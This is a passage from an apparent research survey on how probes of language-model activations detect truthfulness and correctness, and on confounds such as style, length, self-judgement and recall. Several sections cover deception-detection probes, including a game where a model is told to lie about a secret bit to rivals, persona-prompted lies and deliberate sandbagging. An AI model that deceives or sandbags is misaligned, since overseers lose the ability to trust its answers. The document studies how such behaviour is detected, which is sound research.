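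| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.976 | 0.105 |
| The same, plus questions with forced wrong answers (new probe) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 0.978 | 1.000 |

The first two probes do well when the prompt gives away the label, but rank the answers backwards when both kinds of answer follow the persona prompt. This happens because of their training data. The first probe saw the same true statements after both instructions and never saw a false one, so it could learn only the difference between the instructions. The "Did you lie?" probe also learned from answers whose system prompt reveals the label. The probes in the next two rows, whose training prompts don't predict the label, score about the same in both tests.

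The failure of the "Did you lie?" probe must depend on the persona prompt. Placing a text after a prompt that didn't produce it could disrupt the activations, but that alone can't explain the failure, because the probe scores 0.991 after the assistant prompt, where the false answers are equally out of place.

To find out what the probes were tracking, von Klinski and colleagues built tests in which the truth goes against some other property:

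- For likelihood, the model sees earlier rounds of questions in which wrong answers earn points, so that a wrong answer becomes the more likely continuation.
- For persona belief, the system prompt describes a character who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, but it doesn't tell the model to say so.
- For compliance, the system prompt requires square brackets around the answer, and the model sees "(13)" and "[11]" as answers to 7 + 6.

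With Llama, all but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.5 on compliance, and the remaining one often ranks answers backwards on other tests. The probes apparently learned to equate truth with following instructions, because the true answers in their training data usually do follow instructions.

The new probe's training set adds examples that break this link. For example, the system prompt tells the model always to answer "No", and the correct answer to the question is "Yes". The training set includes both answers and labels them by whether they are factually correct. A version trained on only the original two topics, city locations and Spanish vocabulary, scored almost the same as the full probe, so the improvement comes from these examples and not from the extra topic. The perfect scores on the special tests are weaker evidence than the persona results, because the training data was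 designed to break the same links as those tests. In the persona tests, the new probe scored at least 0.900 with all three models, whether the answers followed their own prompts or the persona prompt.

However, the three tests don't cover every way a probe can fail. With Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on all three but only 0.171 when both answers followed the persona prompt.

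This design crosses the prompt with the answer, but it doesn't cross the answer's truth with its style. The true answer to whether the Moon landing took place on a film set mentions "overwhelming evidence and expert consensus", while the false one begins "It's obvious that the government faked" it. A probe could separate many such pairs by detecting the assistant's measured tone. Testing for this would require true answers in the voice of a conspiracy theorist and false ones in the voice of an assistant.

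### Moving statements away from familiar text

Kumar changed the style of the answers but kept the probe fixed, so AUROC can drop either because the activations no longer contain the information or because they now encode it in a different direction from the one the probe uses. Training a new probe on the altered text distinguishes these cases, because the new probe can succeed only if the information is still there.

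Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered true and false statements with typos, extra punctuation, an inverted word order like Yoda's in *Star Wars*, or machine translation into French and Spanish. They trained and tested separate probes on each version, for ten models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, and used perplexity to measure how unfamiliar each version was to the model.

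Linear and nonlinear probes on Llama 3.1 8B both reached an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the simplest original statements, but did worse as perplexity rose. The model's self-judgement, P(True), fell even faster. The decline appeared on all four datasets and was about as steep when the researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly in a standard benchmark. Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model, had the steepest decline with the nonlinear probe.

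Haller and colleagues conclude that models have brittle knowledge that depends on resemblance to their training text. A model may instead retain the fact but fail to recover the meaning of the damaged sentence. If typos turn "Steiger" into an unrecognizable string, the model can't evaluate a claim about him, even if it has stored who won. The fall in P(True) fits both explanations. Distinguishing them would require asking the model to restore the original sentence and checking whether the probe still fails on sentences the model restores correctly.

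Negation, which swaps true and false, affected neither perplexity nor the AUROC of a nonlinear probe trained on negated statements. In earlier work, similar probes trained on unnegated statements had failed on negated ones. That failure therefore probably came from the probes and not from missing information. Translation hardly raised perplexity but lowered the AUROC considerably, so unfamiliar wording can't explain the whole pattern. Models may know less in French and Spanish, or the automatic translation may have changed some of the claims.

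*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) tested a fixed probe direction on reworded questions. The direction had separated honest from dishonest cases almost perfectly on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The researchers reworded 106 held-out questions by replacing words, by changing the sentence structure, and by translating them into another language and back. Across five models, the AUROC dropped from at least 0.9997 to between 0.52 and 0.59. Replacing individual words was enough to cause the drop, even though the question stays recognizable and requires the same knowledge. But the drop measures the effect of wording only if the direction also scores near 1.0 on those held-out questions in their original wording.

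Varied training data can help here too. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained correctness probes on five question sets, using 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. Probes trained on one set scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on the others. Training on several sets together raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 for instruction-tuned models of at least 1 billion parameters. The sets differ in subject and task as well as in wording, so the result doesn't show how much of the original failure was due to style.

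### Adding the words without the reasoning

Another method is to add the surface style to text that lacks the content. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, did this with autoencoder features that respond more strongly to written-out reasoning than to ordinary web text. Reasoning traces often contain words like "wait" and "let", so a feature may respond to those words and not to the reasoning.

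The researchers used six models of 2 to 12 billion parameters in 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. In each combination, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from other text. They found the words that activated each feature most and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. They measured the effect as Cohen's $d$, the change in the average activation divided by the standard deviation. They counted a feature as responding to words if $d$ was at least 0.2 and statistically significant, and 45 to 90 percent of the features responded. In the seven model and layer combinations that the main results cover, 23 to 66 percent had a large effect, with $d$ of at least 0.8.

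Each feature's score was its strongest result across several ways of inserting the words, which makes a positive result more likely. More importantly, a feature that responds to "wait" might also respond to reasoning. The insertion test covers only text that has reasoning words but no reasoning, and it is just as important to test reasoning without those words.

Ma and colleagues tested 248 of the features that hadn't responded to inserted words. For each one, another language model guessed what the feature detects, then wrote non-reasoning text meant to activate it and paraphrases of reasoning meant to leave it inactive. None of the 248 features passed. The test is very demanding, because the language model had up to ten rounds to find exceptions and a few of each kind were enough to end the search. Few features of any kind might pass, so the insertion results are more informative.

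Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why autoencoders might prefer the words. They model an activation as $h=av_1+bg$, where $v_1$ is a fixed direction for a recurring cue such as "wait". The vector $g$ stands for the rest of the reasoning, which varies from text to text and spreads over $k-1$ other directions. The autoencoder pays a penalty $\lambda$ for each unit of activation. In this model, the average squared size of what it keeps from $bg$ is at most

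$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u},\qquad u=\frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}.$$

With $a=b=1$, $\lambda=0.5$ and 100 directions, $u$ is 2.5, and the autoencoder keeps at most 1.4 percent of the squared size of the varying part. The penalty shrinks every component by 0.25 and sets any component smaller than that to zero. The cue shrinks only from 1 to 0.75, but each of the 100 other components is typically about 0.1 and is set to zero. So an autoencoder can discard the reasoning and keep the word even when the activations contain both. This applies to individual features, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that many features together might still represent reasoning. A linear probe can also combine many small components.

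### One template, two pooling rules

The effect of a new format on a probe can depend on how the researcher pools the tokens, even when every answer gets the same format. In an informal experiment published only as a forum post, the author trained probes on role-playing responses and tested them on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately answers badly. The author ran 912 finished responses from a larger model through Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, then replaced each response with a single sentence stating its chosen answer.

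| Pooling | Original response | Fixed template | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Average over the last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The two changes differ by 0.400, with a 95 percent interval of 0.350 to 0.448. Both AUROCs with the template are below 0.5, so it isn't safe to conclude either that the original format had been hiding the signal, as whole-response pooling alone might suggest, or that the template destroyed it, as the last four tokens alone might suggest.

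The template also changes much more than the format. It removes the reasoning that had led the original graders to label a response as sandbagging, but keeps the label. It shortens the response and always puts the chosen answer within the last four tokens. The experiment shows that the effect of a rewrite depends on the pooling rule, but it doesn't show which of these changes is responsible. Even without activations, a score based only on which dataset a question came from predicted the labels with an AUROC of 0.946.

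### What else changes in a rewrite

Researchers who rewrite an answer usually want to change only its style, but some styles also affect the claim. A sarcastic answer might read "Oh sure, Paul Newman won", which is literally false but conveys that he didn't. For the childlike style, Kumar asks the model to respond as a five-year-old, who wouldn't know who won an Oscar in 1968. The models also wrote new answers for each style instead of rewording old ones, so the facts could change too. Sarcasm had the lowest AUROC of the held-out styles even after varied training, perhaps because it complicates what counts as honest.

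Added detail has a similar effect. The long correct answer about Steiger includes the claim that he played a police chief, and a model may have high confidence in the award but not in the role. If a probe gives the longer answer a lower score, it could be correctly detecting this lower confidence.

Hedging is harder to separate from content, because the words "I am not certain" are a matter of style but also state the speaker's confidence. Under teacher forcing, the activations after these words may represent the speaker as uncertain. If so, a probe for expressed confidence should give a lower score, but a probe for stored knowledge should not. The crossed design can measure how much hedging changes a probe's score, but whether that change is an error depends on what the probe is meant to detect.

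A rewrite may also be less natural to the model than the original, because a language model with a recognizable style of its own wrote it or because the model would almost never produce such text. Rewriting both the known and the unknown answers with the same tool keeps that tool's style from predicting the label. Comparing the model's probabilities for the texts before and after rewriting can show how unfamiliar they have become, although Haller and colleagues' translation results show that perplexity doesn't catch every harmful change. Haller and colleagues chose artificial alterations partly because it is hard to generate paraphrases automatically that keep the meaning and still look unfamiliar enough. If a paraphrase is too mild, such as one that adds only a few words before "Rod Steiger", a style probe may pass the test because almost all of the original style is still there.

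## Answers to the same question, and cases where the candidate explanations disagree

Rewriting answers controls their style but can produce texts that the model would never write. Researchers can instead sample several answers to one question from the model itself and compare the correct ones with the wrong ones. These answers share the question's topic, difficulty and required knowledge, so a probe can't tell them apart by detecting the kind of question. They can still differ in length and style, and the model may be more confident in some than in others.

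### What a same-question comparison removes

Suppose a model answers ten questions ten times each. It gets nine of ten answers right on each of the five easy questions and one of ten right on each of the five hard ones. A score that depends only on the question could give 1 to every answer to an easy question and 0 to every answer to a hard one. Of the 2,500 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, this score ranks 2,025 correctly and 25 incorrectly, and ties on 450, so its AUROC is 0.90. Within any single question, all ten answers get the same score, so its AUROC is 0.50.

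If the question adds the same vector $q$ to the activations of both answers, a linear probe's comparison removes it exactly:

$$w^{\top}(q+a^{+})-w^{\top}(q+a^{-})=w^{\top}(a^{+}-a^{-}),$$

where $a^{+}$ and $a^{-}$ are what the correct and the wrong answer contribute. The cancellation is only approximate if the question affects a long answer's activations differently from a short one's.

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) sampled ten answers to each question and computed a probe's AUROC across all answers and within each question. The within-question AUROC was well above chance but lower than the overall AUROC on every dataset, which the paper takes as a sign that the overall figure mainly reflects differences between questions. Counting how many of the ten samples gave the same answer worked about as well as the probe.

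Grouping questions by difficulty is a coarser form of the same control. Among Kazei's older, better-known questions, Qwen3-1.7B's activations improved the accuracy of predicting correctness by 3.0 percentage points, again within the variation between test folds.

Answers to the same question still need to be matched for length and style. A probe for hedging would correctly rank "Rod Steiger." and the long hedged answer about Paul Newman. The way researchers collect the pairs can also add differences. Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on questions that the model answered correctly when it always picked the most probable next token, assuming that it probably knew those answers. To get the wrong answers, they sampled more randomly until the model made a mistake. The correct answers therefore always consisted of the model's most probable tokens, and the probe could have learned to detect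 that.

Same-question pairs also exist only for questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong. This excludes facts it has learned securely and many that it never learned. The model's knowledge is the same for both answers in a pair, so the comparison tests only whether the activations indicate which answer is better.

### Reading the same number of tokens

A researcher can hold length fixed by cutting every answer after the same number of tokens. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* combines this with pairs of answers to the same question. Its model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its 48 layers four times for each token. The model was given a few facts and rules and had to decide whether a statement was true, false or unknown. The probe used activations averaged over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of the response, and only included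 responses that hadn't stated an answer by that point.

The study set the cut at 48, the longest at which at least three quarters of the training responses had not yet stated an answer, without looking at which responses were correct. An earlier version of the test used all the text up to the line that gives the final answer, but 56 percent of the responses in one set had already stated the correct conclusion by then. On mathematics problems, the earlier version also cut the text where the correct number first appeared, so the amount of text depended on whether the model got the number right.

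One of the baselines is a TF-IDF classifier. TF-IDF stands for term frequency–inverse document frequency, and it represents a text by its words. In the basic version, a word that occurs $n$ times in the text, and in $d$ of the $N$ texts in the collection, gets the weight

$$n\times\log\frac{N}{d}.$$

A word that appears in every text gets a weight of zero, and one that appears in a hundredth of them gets 4.6 per occurrence. The classifier here used single words, pairs of words and short strings of characters, and a logistic regression turned their weights into a prediction.

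The table gives AUROCs for two sets of questions. The last column covers 73 pairs of responses from 43 questions in the second set, each pairing a correct and a wrong response to the same question. DeBERTa is a language model fine-tuned to predict correctness from the same text.

| Information used | First set | Second set | Same-question pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of the 48 tokens | 0.515 | 0.530 | |
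| Log-probabilities and question features | | 0.681 | 0.52 |
| TF-IDF | 0.641 | | 0.75 |
| DeBERTa | 0.770 | 0.701 | 0.719 |
| Activations | 0.758 | 0.683 | 0.740 |
| Activations, log-probabilities and question features | | 0.734 | 0.69 |

On the first set, the activations clearly beat the log-probabilities and the TF-IDF classifier, but neither baseline explicitly included how hard the question was. For the second set, with 1,164 new questions, the study added prompt length, the number of reasoning steps needed, the correct option and three other features. The activations then improved the AUROC by only 0.053, with a 95 percent interval of −0.006 to 0.109. Whether the interval excludes zero depends on how the software splits the questions for cross-validation, and it did so in 16 of 31 possible splits.

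The probe's score of 0.740 on same-question pairs (interval 0.636 to 0.831) can't come from difficulty or the amount of text, so the activations contain some sign of whether this particular attempt will succeed. The 48 tokens of text contain it too, since TF-IDF ranks these pairs as well as the probe does.

Cutting responses at a fixed point doesn't remove information in the activations about what comes after the cut. The study also scored all 237 same-question pairs in the second set, with probes not trained on the question being scored. The probes ranked 76 percent of pairs correctly when the wrong response stated its answer earlier than the correct one (185 pairs), but only 52 percent in the other 52 pairs. They may be detecting that the model is about to rush to an answer, which is associated with mistakes on this task.

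Two attempts to repeat the result were inconclusive. On school mathematics problems, the probe ranked 53 percent of 253 same-question pairs correctly (interval 45 to 61 percent). On the same logic questions with a related model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, it ranked 57 percent of 102 pairs correctly (interval 46 to 67 percent).

### Two labels that always coincide

Matching correct and wrong answers on question and length leaves every other difference between them in place. If some property always accompanies correctness in the training data, even perfect accuracy on similar data cannot show whether a probe detects correctness or that property.

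In the preprint *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) calls this perfect aliasing and demonstrates it with a game. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and flip for a rival. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always equal, so a researcher who uses only those conversations to train one probe to predict the true bit and another to predict the prescribed answer gets the same probe twice.

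In conversations with rivals, the two labels are always opposite. Every pair that a score ranks correctly for one label, it ranks incorrectly for the other, so

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}+\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed}}=1.$$

Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 versions of the instruction to deceive rivals. For one version, a probe trained on its own ally conversations and a probe carried over from another version both passed the usual kind of test, classifying every held-out ally conversation correctly. On rival conversations, where the labels disagreed, their AUROCs for the true bit were nearly opposite, at 0.080 for the first probe and 0.986 for the second.

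Training a probe on both ally and rival conversations separates the labels. In Gemma-2-9B, trained by reinforcement learning to play the game, a probe trained only on ally conversations scored 0.006 on rival ones, while a probe trained on both scored 1.000. The second probe had about twice as many examples, so separating the labels may not explain the whole gain. The secret bit also appears in the prompt, and the probe may be reading a retained copy of it. When the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities, a probe trained on both kinds of conversation couldn't detect it until after layer 16, which copying alone wouldn't explain.

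The same argument applies to length. Suppose 980 of 1,000 answers are either short and correct or long and wrong, and the other 20 are either long and correct or short and wrong. A rule that labels short answers correct and long answers wrong is 98 percent accurate. So is a probe that detects correctness but makes random mistakes on 2 percent of answers. The length rule gets all 20 exceptions wrong, while the probe gets about 19 or 20 of them right.

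### Correct answers that the model rejects

*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026), a single-author preprint, looks for cases where an answer's correctness and the model's own judgement of it disagree. A model generally judges its correct answers to be correct more often than its wrong ones, so a probe trained on correctness could be predicting the model's judgement instead.

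Lu tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, all instruction-tuned, on mathematics problems and on questions about which actor played a character in a film. Each model answered every question eight times. Lu kept the questions with both correct and wrong answers, picked one of each at random, and asked the same model separately whether it believed each answer was correct. This gives four groups:

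| | Endorsed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | A | B |
| Wrong | C | D |

Lu used the activations at the last token of the answer, before the model saw the request for a judgement. With $\mu_A$ for the average activation in group A, and so on, Lu computed three directions:

$$\begin{aligned}
W_{\text{mix}}&=\mu_A-\mu_D,\\
W_{\text{meta}}&=\tfrac12\big[(\mu_A-\mu_B)+(\mu_C-\mu_D)\big],\\
W_{\text{truth}}&=\tfrac12\big[(\mu_A-\mu_C)+(\mu_B-\mu_D)\big].
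\end{aligned}$$

The direction $W_{\text{mix}}$ compares correct, endorsed answers with wrong, rejected ones, so both properties change together. $W_{\text{meta}}$ compares endorsed with rejected answers, separately for correct and wrong answers, and averages the two differences. $W_{\text{truth}}$ compares correct with wrong answers, separately for endorsed and rejected answers, and averages in the same way. $W_{\text{mix}}$ is the sum of $W_{\text{meta}}$ and $W_{\text{truth}}$.

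A small example shows why groups B and C are decisive. Suppose correctness moves the activation by 1 along one axis, and self-judgement moves it by 2 along a perpendicular axis. The average activations are then (1, 2) for A, (1, −2) for B, (−1, 2) for C and (−1, −2) for D, and $W_{\text{mix}}$ is (2, 4). Along this direction, A scores 10 and D scores −10, which looks like perfect detection of correctness. But C, the wrong endorsed answers, scores 6 and B, the correct rejected answers, scores −6, whereas a direction that followed correctness would rank B above C.

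In most layers, $W_{\text{mix}}$ ranked C above B. Lu's use of the judgements to build it is only part of the reason, because a direction built from correctness labels alone, the average correct activation minus the average wrong one, also ranked C above B in every test across subjects. That direction is the average difference between two answers to the same question, so pairing answers by question doesn't keep self-judgement out of it. Self-judgement still enters because it is correlated with correctness. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B endorsed 93 percent of its selected correct answers and 75 percent of the wrong ones.

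The table shows results for directions computed on one subject and tested on groups B and C in the other. The results are averaged over the middle-to-late layers.

| Model | Computed on → tested on | Correctness labels only: AUROC for C above B | $W_{\text{meta}}$: AUROC for self-judgement | $W_{\text{truth}}$: AUROC for correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics → films | 0.722 | 0.750 | 0.300 |
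| Qwen2.5-7B | Films → mathematics | 0.653 | 0.670 | 0.368 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics → films | 0.794 | 0.823 | 0.222 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Films → mathematics | 0.567 | 0.572 | 0.434 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Mathematics → films | 0.721 | 0.708 | 0.286 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Films → mathematics | 0.788 | 0.781 | 0.215 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Mathematics → films | 0.874 | 0.928 | 0.167 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Films → mathematics | 0.686 | 0.776 | 0.441 |

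In transfer between subjects, $W_{\text{meta}}$ always ranks self-judgement better than guessing, and $W_{\text{truth}}$ always ranks correctness worse than guessing. The two labels are opposites on these answers, as in Jayabahu's rival conversations, so an AUROC of 0.167 for correctness is equivalent to 0.833 for self-judgement. $W_{\text{truth}}$ also does poorly within a subject, where it beats guessing only for Llama-3.1-8B in mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.693.

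The activations may contain information about correctness despite these low scores. In the example above, $W_{\text{truth}}$ works because the two axes are perpendicular. If the angle between them is less than 60 degrees, $W_{\text{truth}}$ picks up so much self-judgement that it ranks C above B, although correctness still has its own effect. Lu's analysis of all four groups fits this. With the question and the judgement held fixed, the $W_{\text{truth}}$ score was higher for correct answers in all eight tests, but it depended more strongly on self-judgement. A probe trained to separate correctness from self-judgement might do better, but Lu didn't test one.

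Length doesn't explain the result. For Llama on mathematics problems, the combined length of question and answer differed by 1.2 standard deviations between groups B and C. When Lu matched the groups on length, the gap between the last two columns grew from 0.138 to 0.415 for Llama and shrank from 0.334 to 0.198 for OLMo on the same problems. Lu also used regression to remove the effects of the response's length and average log-probability from the scores, and the gap was still at least 0.180 in all eight tests. Style could vary little in the film answers, which consist of a name, but more in the written reasoning for the mathematics problems.

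The result is limited evidence about ordinary answers because it comes from selected cases. Qwen2.5-7B gave both a correct and a wrong answer to only 1,101 of 17,856 film questions. Lu then kept a pair only if the model put each answer's probability of being correct at 0.7 or above, or at 0.3 or below. This left 362 of 1,584 pairs for OLMo in mathematics. Dropping the uncertain judgements makes endorsed and rejected answers more distinct, which probably strengthens the effect of self-judgement relative to that of correctness. However, Lu reports that the main pattern also holds with other thresholds.

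A model's judgement of its own answers may also reflect a general tendency to say yes or no. Llama rejected two thirds of its selected correct answers about films. Lu acknowledges that the measure doesn't distinguish between a model checking its answer and merely being committed to it.

Some probes find information that a model's stated judgement lacks. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), Qwen3-0.6B was asked whether a candidate answer followed from given premises, and it answered yes every time. Its accuracy was 50 percent, but a probe on the activations at its answer token had an AUROC of 0.964. The constant answer can't explain the probe's score, but the model's probability of answering yes could still have varied. When the researchers negated the question, 32 of the model's 40 "no" answers were for candidates that didn't follow, so its output did carry some information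 about the difference.

A probe also reached 0.817 from the candidates alone, without the premises in the input, compared with 0.962 when the premises were included. About two thirds of its advantage over guessing could therefore be achieved without checking whether anything followed from the premises.

### Errors that come from recall

A model can judge an answer only by what it has learned, which may be misleading. Cheang and colleagues separate errors that rely on stored information about the subject of the question, such as giving Chicago as Obama's birthplace, from errors that don't. They gave Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 sentences to complete and blocked attention from carrying information from the subject's name to the last token.

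The researchers classified an error as associated with the subject if the model's probabilities for the next token changed more than they did on average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

The table shows how well different detectors separate each kind of error from correct answers.

| Information used | Associated, Llama | Unassociated, Llama | Associated, Mistral | Unassociated, Mistral |
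|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Activations at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

This happens because of how these models recall facts. Early layers gather information about the subject at the tokens of its name, attention in the middle layers carries it to the last token, and later layers turn it into an answer. When Cheang and colleagues disturbed each of these steps, the output changed about as much for associated errors as for correct answers, and less for unassociated errors. By layer 25 of Llama, the last-token activations for correct answers and associated errors had spread out, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 within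 each group (1 means two vectors point the same way). The average was about 0.5 for unassociated errors, because the model had added less information about the subject.

None of these steps checks whether the answer is correct. Paul Newman was nominated for the award that Steiger won, so texts about the 1968 ceremony are likely to mention both men. If a model has learned a stronger link to Newman than to Steiger, it can recall "Paul Newman" by the same process it would use for the correct name. A probe that detects successful recall would then give the wrong answer a high score.

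Part of this result follows from the definitions, because the researchers used attention to sort the errors and the groups were therefore expected to differ in attention. They acknowledge this and rely on the other two steps as independent evidence.

Comparing different questions also makes difficulty a confounder again. Page views alone separate Llama's unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.87. Unassociated errors made up 94 percent of answers about the least viewed subjects and 34 percent of those about the most viewed. Much of the 0.93 AUROC for activations could therefore come from recognizing obscure names. The 0.69 for associated errors is harder to explain this way, since page views don't help there, so the activations may contain a weak sign of correctness beyond recall.

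Training the models to refuse ran into the same problem. After training on unassociated errors, Llama refused 82 percent of new ones, but it refused associated errors (28 percent) about as often as questions it had previously answered correctly (29.5 percent). After training on associated errors instead, it refused only 33 percent of new ones.

A model would probably endorse many of its associated errors if asked, which would put them among Lu's wrong endorsed answers. But Cheang and colleagues didn't ask their models to judge the answers, and Lu didn't measure how the models recalled them. A probe that follows self-judgement and one that follows recall could therefore make many of the same mistakes. Telling the probes apart would require cases where self-judgement and recall differ, such as a name that the model recalls strongly but rejects when asked.

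## Reading from query tokens, answer tokens or the whole response

Researchers also have to choose which tokens to read. A probe can pick up length even at the last query token, before the answer exists, because the activations there already carry information about how long the response will be. They also carry the topic and difficulty of the question. Probes that read later in the response tend to predict correctness better, but the activations they read also reflect more of the response's wording.

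### What can affect each activation

| Position | Text that can affect the activation | What can still mislead a probe |
|---|---|---|
| Last query token | The query | Topic, difficulty, prompt length, forecasts of the response |
| Exact answer token | The query, and the response up to the answer | All of these, plus earlier wording, the answer's place in the response, and the answer itself |
| Last response token | The query and the whole response | All of these, plus total length and how the response ends |
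| Average over the response | For each token, everything up to it | All of these, plus the effects of averaging over different lengths |

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, introduced exact answer tokens, which they define as the tokens that, if changed, would change whether the answer is correct, regardless of what the model writes afterwards. They used another language model to find these tokens.

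In the long correct answer about the 1968 Oscar, the clause about the police chief comes after the exact answer, "Rod Steiger", so it can't affect the activation there. But in the long wrong answer, the hedge comes before "Paul Newman" and can affect the activation. Reading at the exact answer doesn't fully remove the effect of length either. "Steiger" is the second word of the short answer and the fourteenth of the long one, so a probe that detects position can distinguish the two answers.

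### Several positions on the same answers

Orgad and colleagues let four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answer freely, left out refusals, and trained a separate linear probe for each position. The table gives AUROCs for two of the models. The WinoBias questions are about which person a pronoun refers to.

| Position | TriviaQA, Mistral | WinoBias, Mistral | Mathematics, Mistral | TriviaQA, Llama | WinoBias, Llama | Mathematics, Llama |
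|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last query token | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Last response token | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

The exact answer token scores highest in every column, and its lead over the last query token is largest in mathematics, where the model works out much of the answer as it writes. For Mistral on TriviaQA, the last response token scores lower than the last query token, even though the model could still draw on the query when it processed the last response token. So a low score at one position doesn't show that the model lacks the information.

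Probes on the exact answer token may do better than probes on other tokens partly because they have access to the answer itself, such as the name "Steiger". An obscure name or an implausible number could indicate an error even without comparing it to the question. Testing this would require running the same answers without their questions.

In *Towards Fully Exploiting LLM Internal States to Enhance Knowledge Boundary Perception*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) found much smaller differences between positions. They trained small neural networks on middle-layer activations from four models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, which answered either directly or after writing out their reasoning. The table gives the percentage of answers that the networks classified correctly, averaged over models and prompts. The last column gives the accuracy of always predicting the more common outcome for each model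 and prompt.

| Questions | Last query token | Last response token | Average over the response | More common outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 68.8 | 70.2 | 71.1 | 65.8 |
| HotpotQA | 76.6 | 76.4 | 76.2 | 72.1 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 66.7 | 69.5 | 70.8 | 59.7 |

Reading the response raises accuracy by at most 4 points on average, and not at all on HotpotQA. Accuracy is a crude measure here, because most answers to two of the three question sets were wrong. When Llama 2 7B answered Natural Questions directly, the network at the last query token got 73.7 percent right, while always predicting "wrong" would have got 73.9 percent. Small differences between positions are therefore hard to interpret. The activations may still have held information, since the networks were trained on equal numbers of correct and wrong answers and weren't adjusted to the real proportions.

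*Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* tested probes on Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Three models answered questions about a passage, and probes trained on Hindi or English answers were used to detect wrong answers in Hinglish. AUROCs ranged from 0.876 to 0.953 at the last prompt token and from 0.924 to 0.991 at the last answer token. The last answer token gave the higher AUROC in all six comparisons, by 0.03 on average.

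These scores probably overstate how well the probes detect errors. The study made its Hinglish questions by replacing words in the Hindi ones, so the Hindi training data contained nearly the same questions. Fewer than 1 percent of Mistral's 2,242 Hinglish answers counted as faithful, so the highest score, 0.991, rests on at most 22 faithful answers. The labels also came from word overlap with a reference answer, which penalizes long answers and answers in the wrong language. The last answer token can reflect both length and language, which may explain part of its advantage.

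Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, inserted a few trained vectors into the model's input to make its activations easier to probe. They tested Qwen3 models of 0.6, 8 and 32 billion parameters on three question sets. In eight of nine cases, their probes did better before the response than ordinary linear probes did near its end. But this comparison changes both the position and the method. The inserted vectors also alter the activations, as the Latent Critic does.

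### What a probe at the answer token relies on

Even at the exact answer token, a probe's prediction doesn't always depend on information from the question. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) blocked later tokens from attending to the question's key words in 12 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, and checked whether the probe's prediction changed. It changed for some answers, which they call question-anchored, but not for others, which they call answer-anchored.

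They then ran the answers through the models without any question. The probe's predictions barely changed for the answer-anchored group but changed a lot for the question-anchored one. So for part of the data, the answer's text is enough to produce the probe's prediction. The prediction could depend on the text's style or, where the answer restates the question, on a fact in the text.

Question-anchored answers were more often correct and were about better-known subjects. Luo and colleagues conclude that models use the connection between question and answer when they have the knowledge, and patterns in the answer when they don't. The way they sorted the answers could also explain this. If blocking the question makes the probe rate most answers as wrong, only answers it had rated as correct can change rating. Those answers are more often correct, so the question-anchored group would be more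 accurate even if models encoded all answers the same way.

A probe on response tokens may also reflect the knowledge of the model that processes the text. Mrykhin and Malykh used teacher forcing to run answers from one model through another. The largest model, Qwen3-32B, usually gave the best detector, even for answers that a smaller model had generated. Qwen3-32B has probably learned more facts than the smaller model.

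### Predicting success from the query

A probe at the last query token gives one score per question, so it can only predict whether the model is likely to succeed. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested such a probe on six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They subtracted the average activation for questions the model got wrong from the average for those it got right, and scored new questions along the resulting direction. Their baseline was a classifier on text embeddings of the question.

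Both methods were trained only on TriviaQA. The table gives their AUROCs on TriviaQA and on four other datasets, which cover people's birth years, the countries of cities, Olympic gold medals, and school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

| Model and method | TriviaQA | Birth years | Cities | Medals | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, activations | 0.804 | 0.722 | 0.732 | 0.680 | 0.534 |
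| Llama 3.1 8B, question text | 0.852 | 0.630 | 0.663 | 0.623 | 0.558 |
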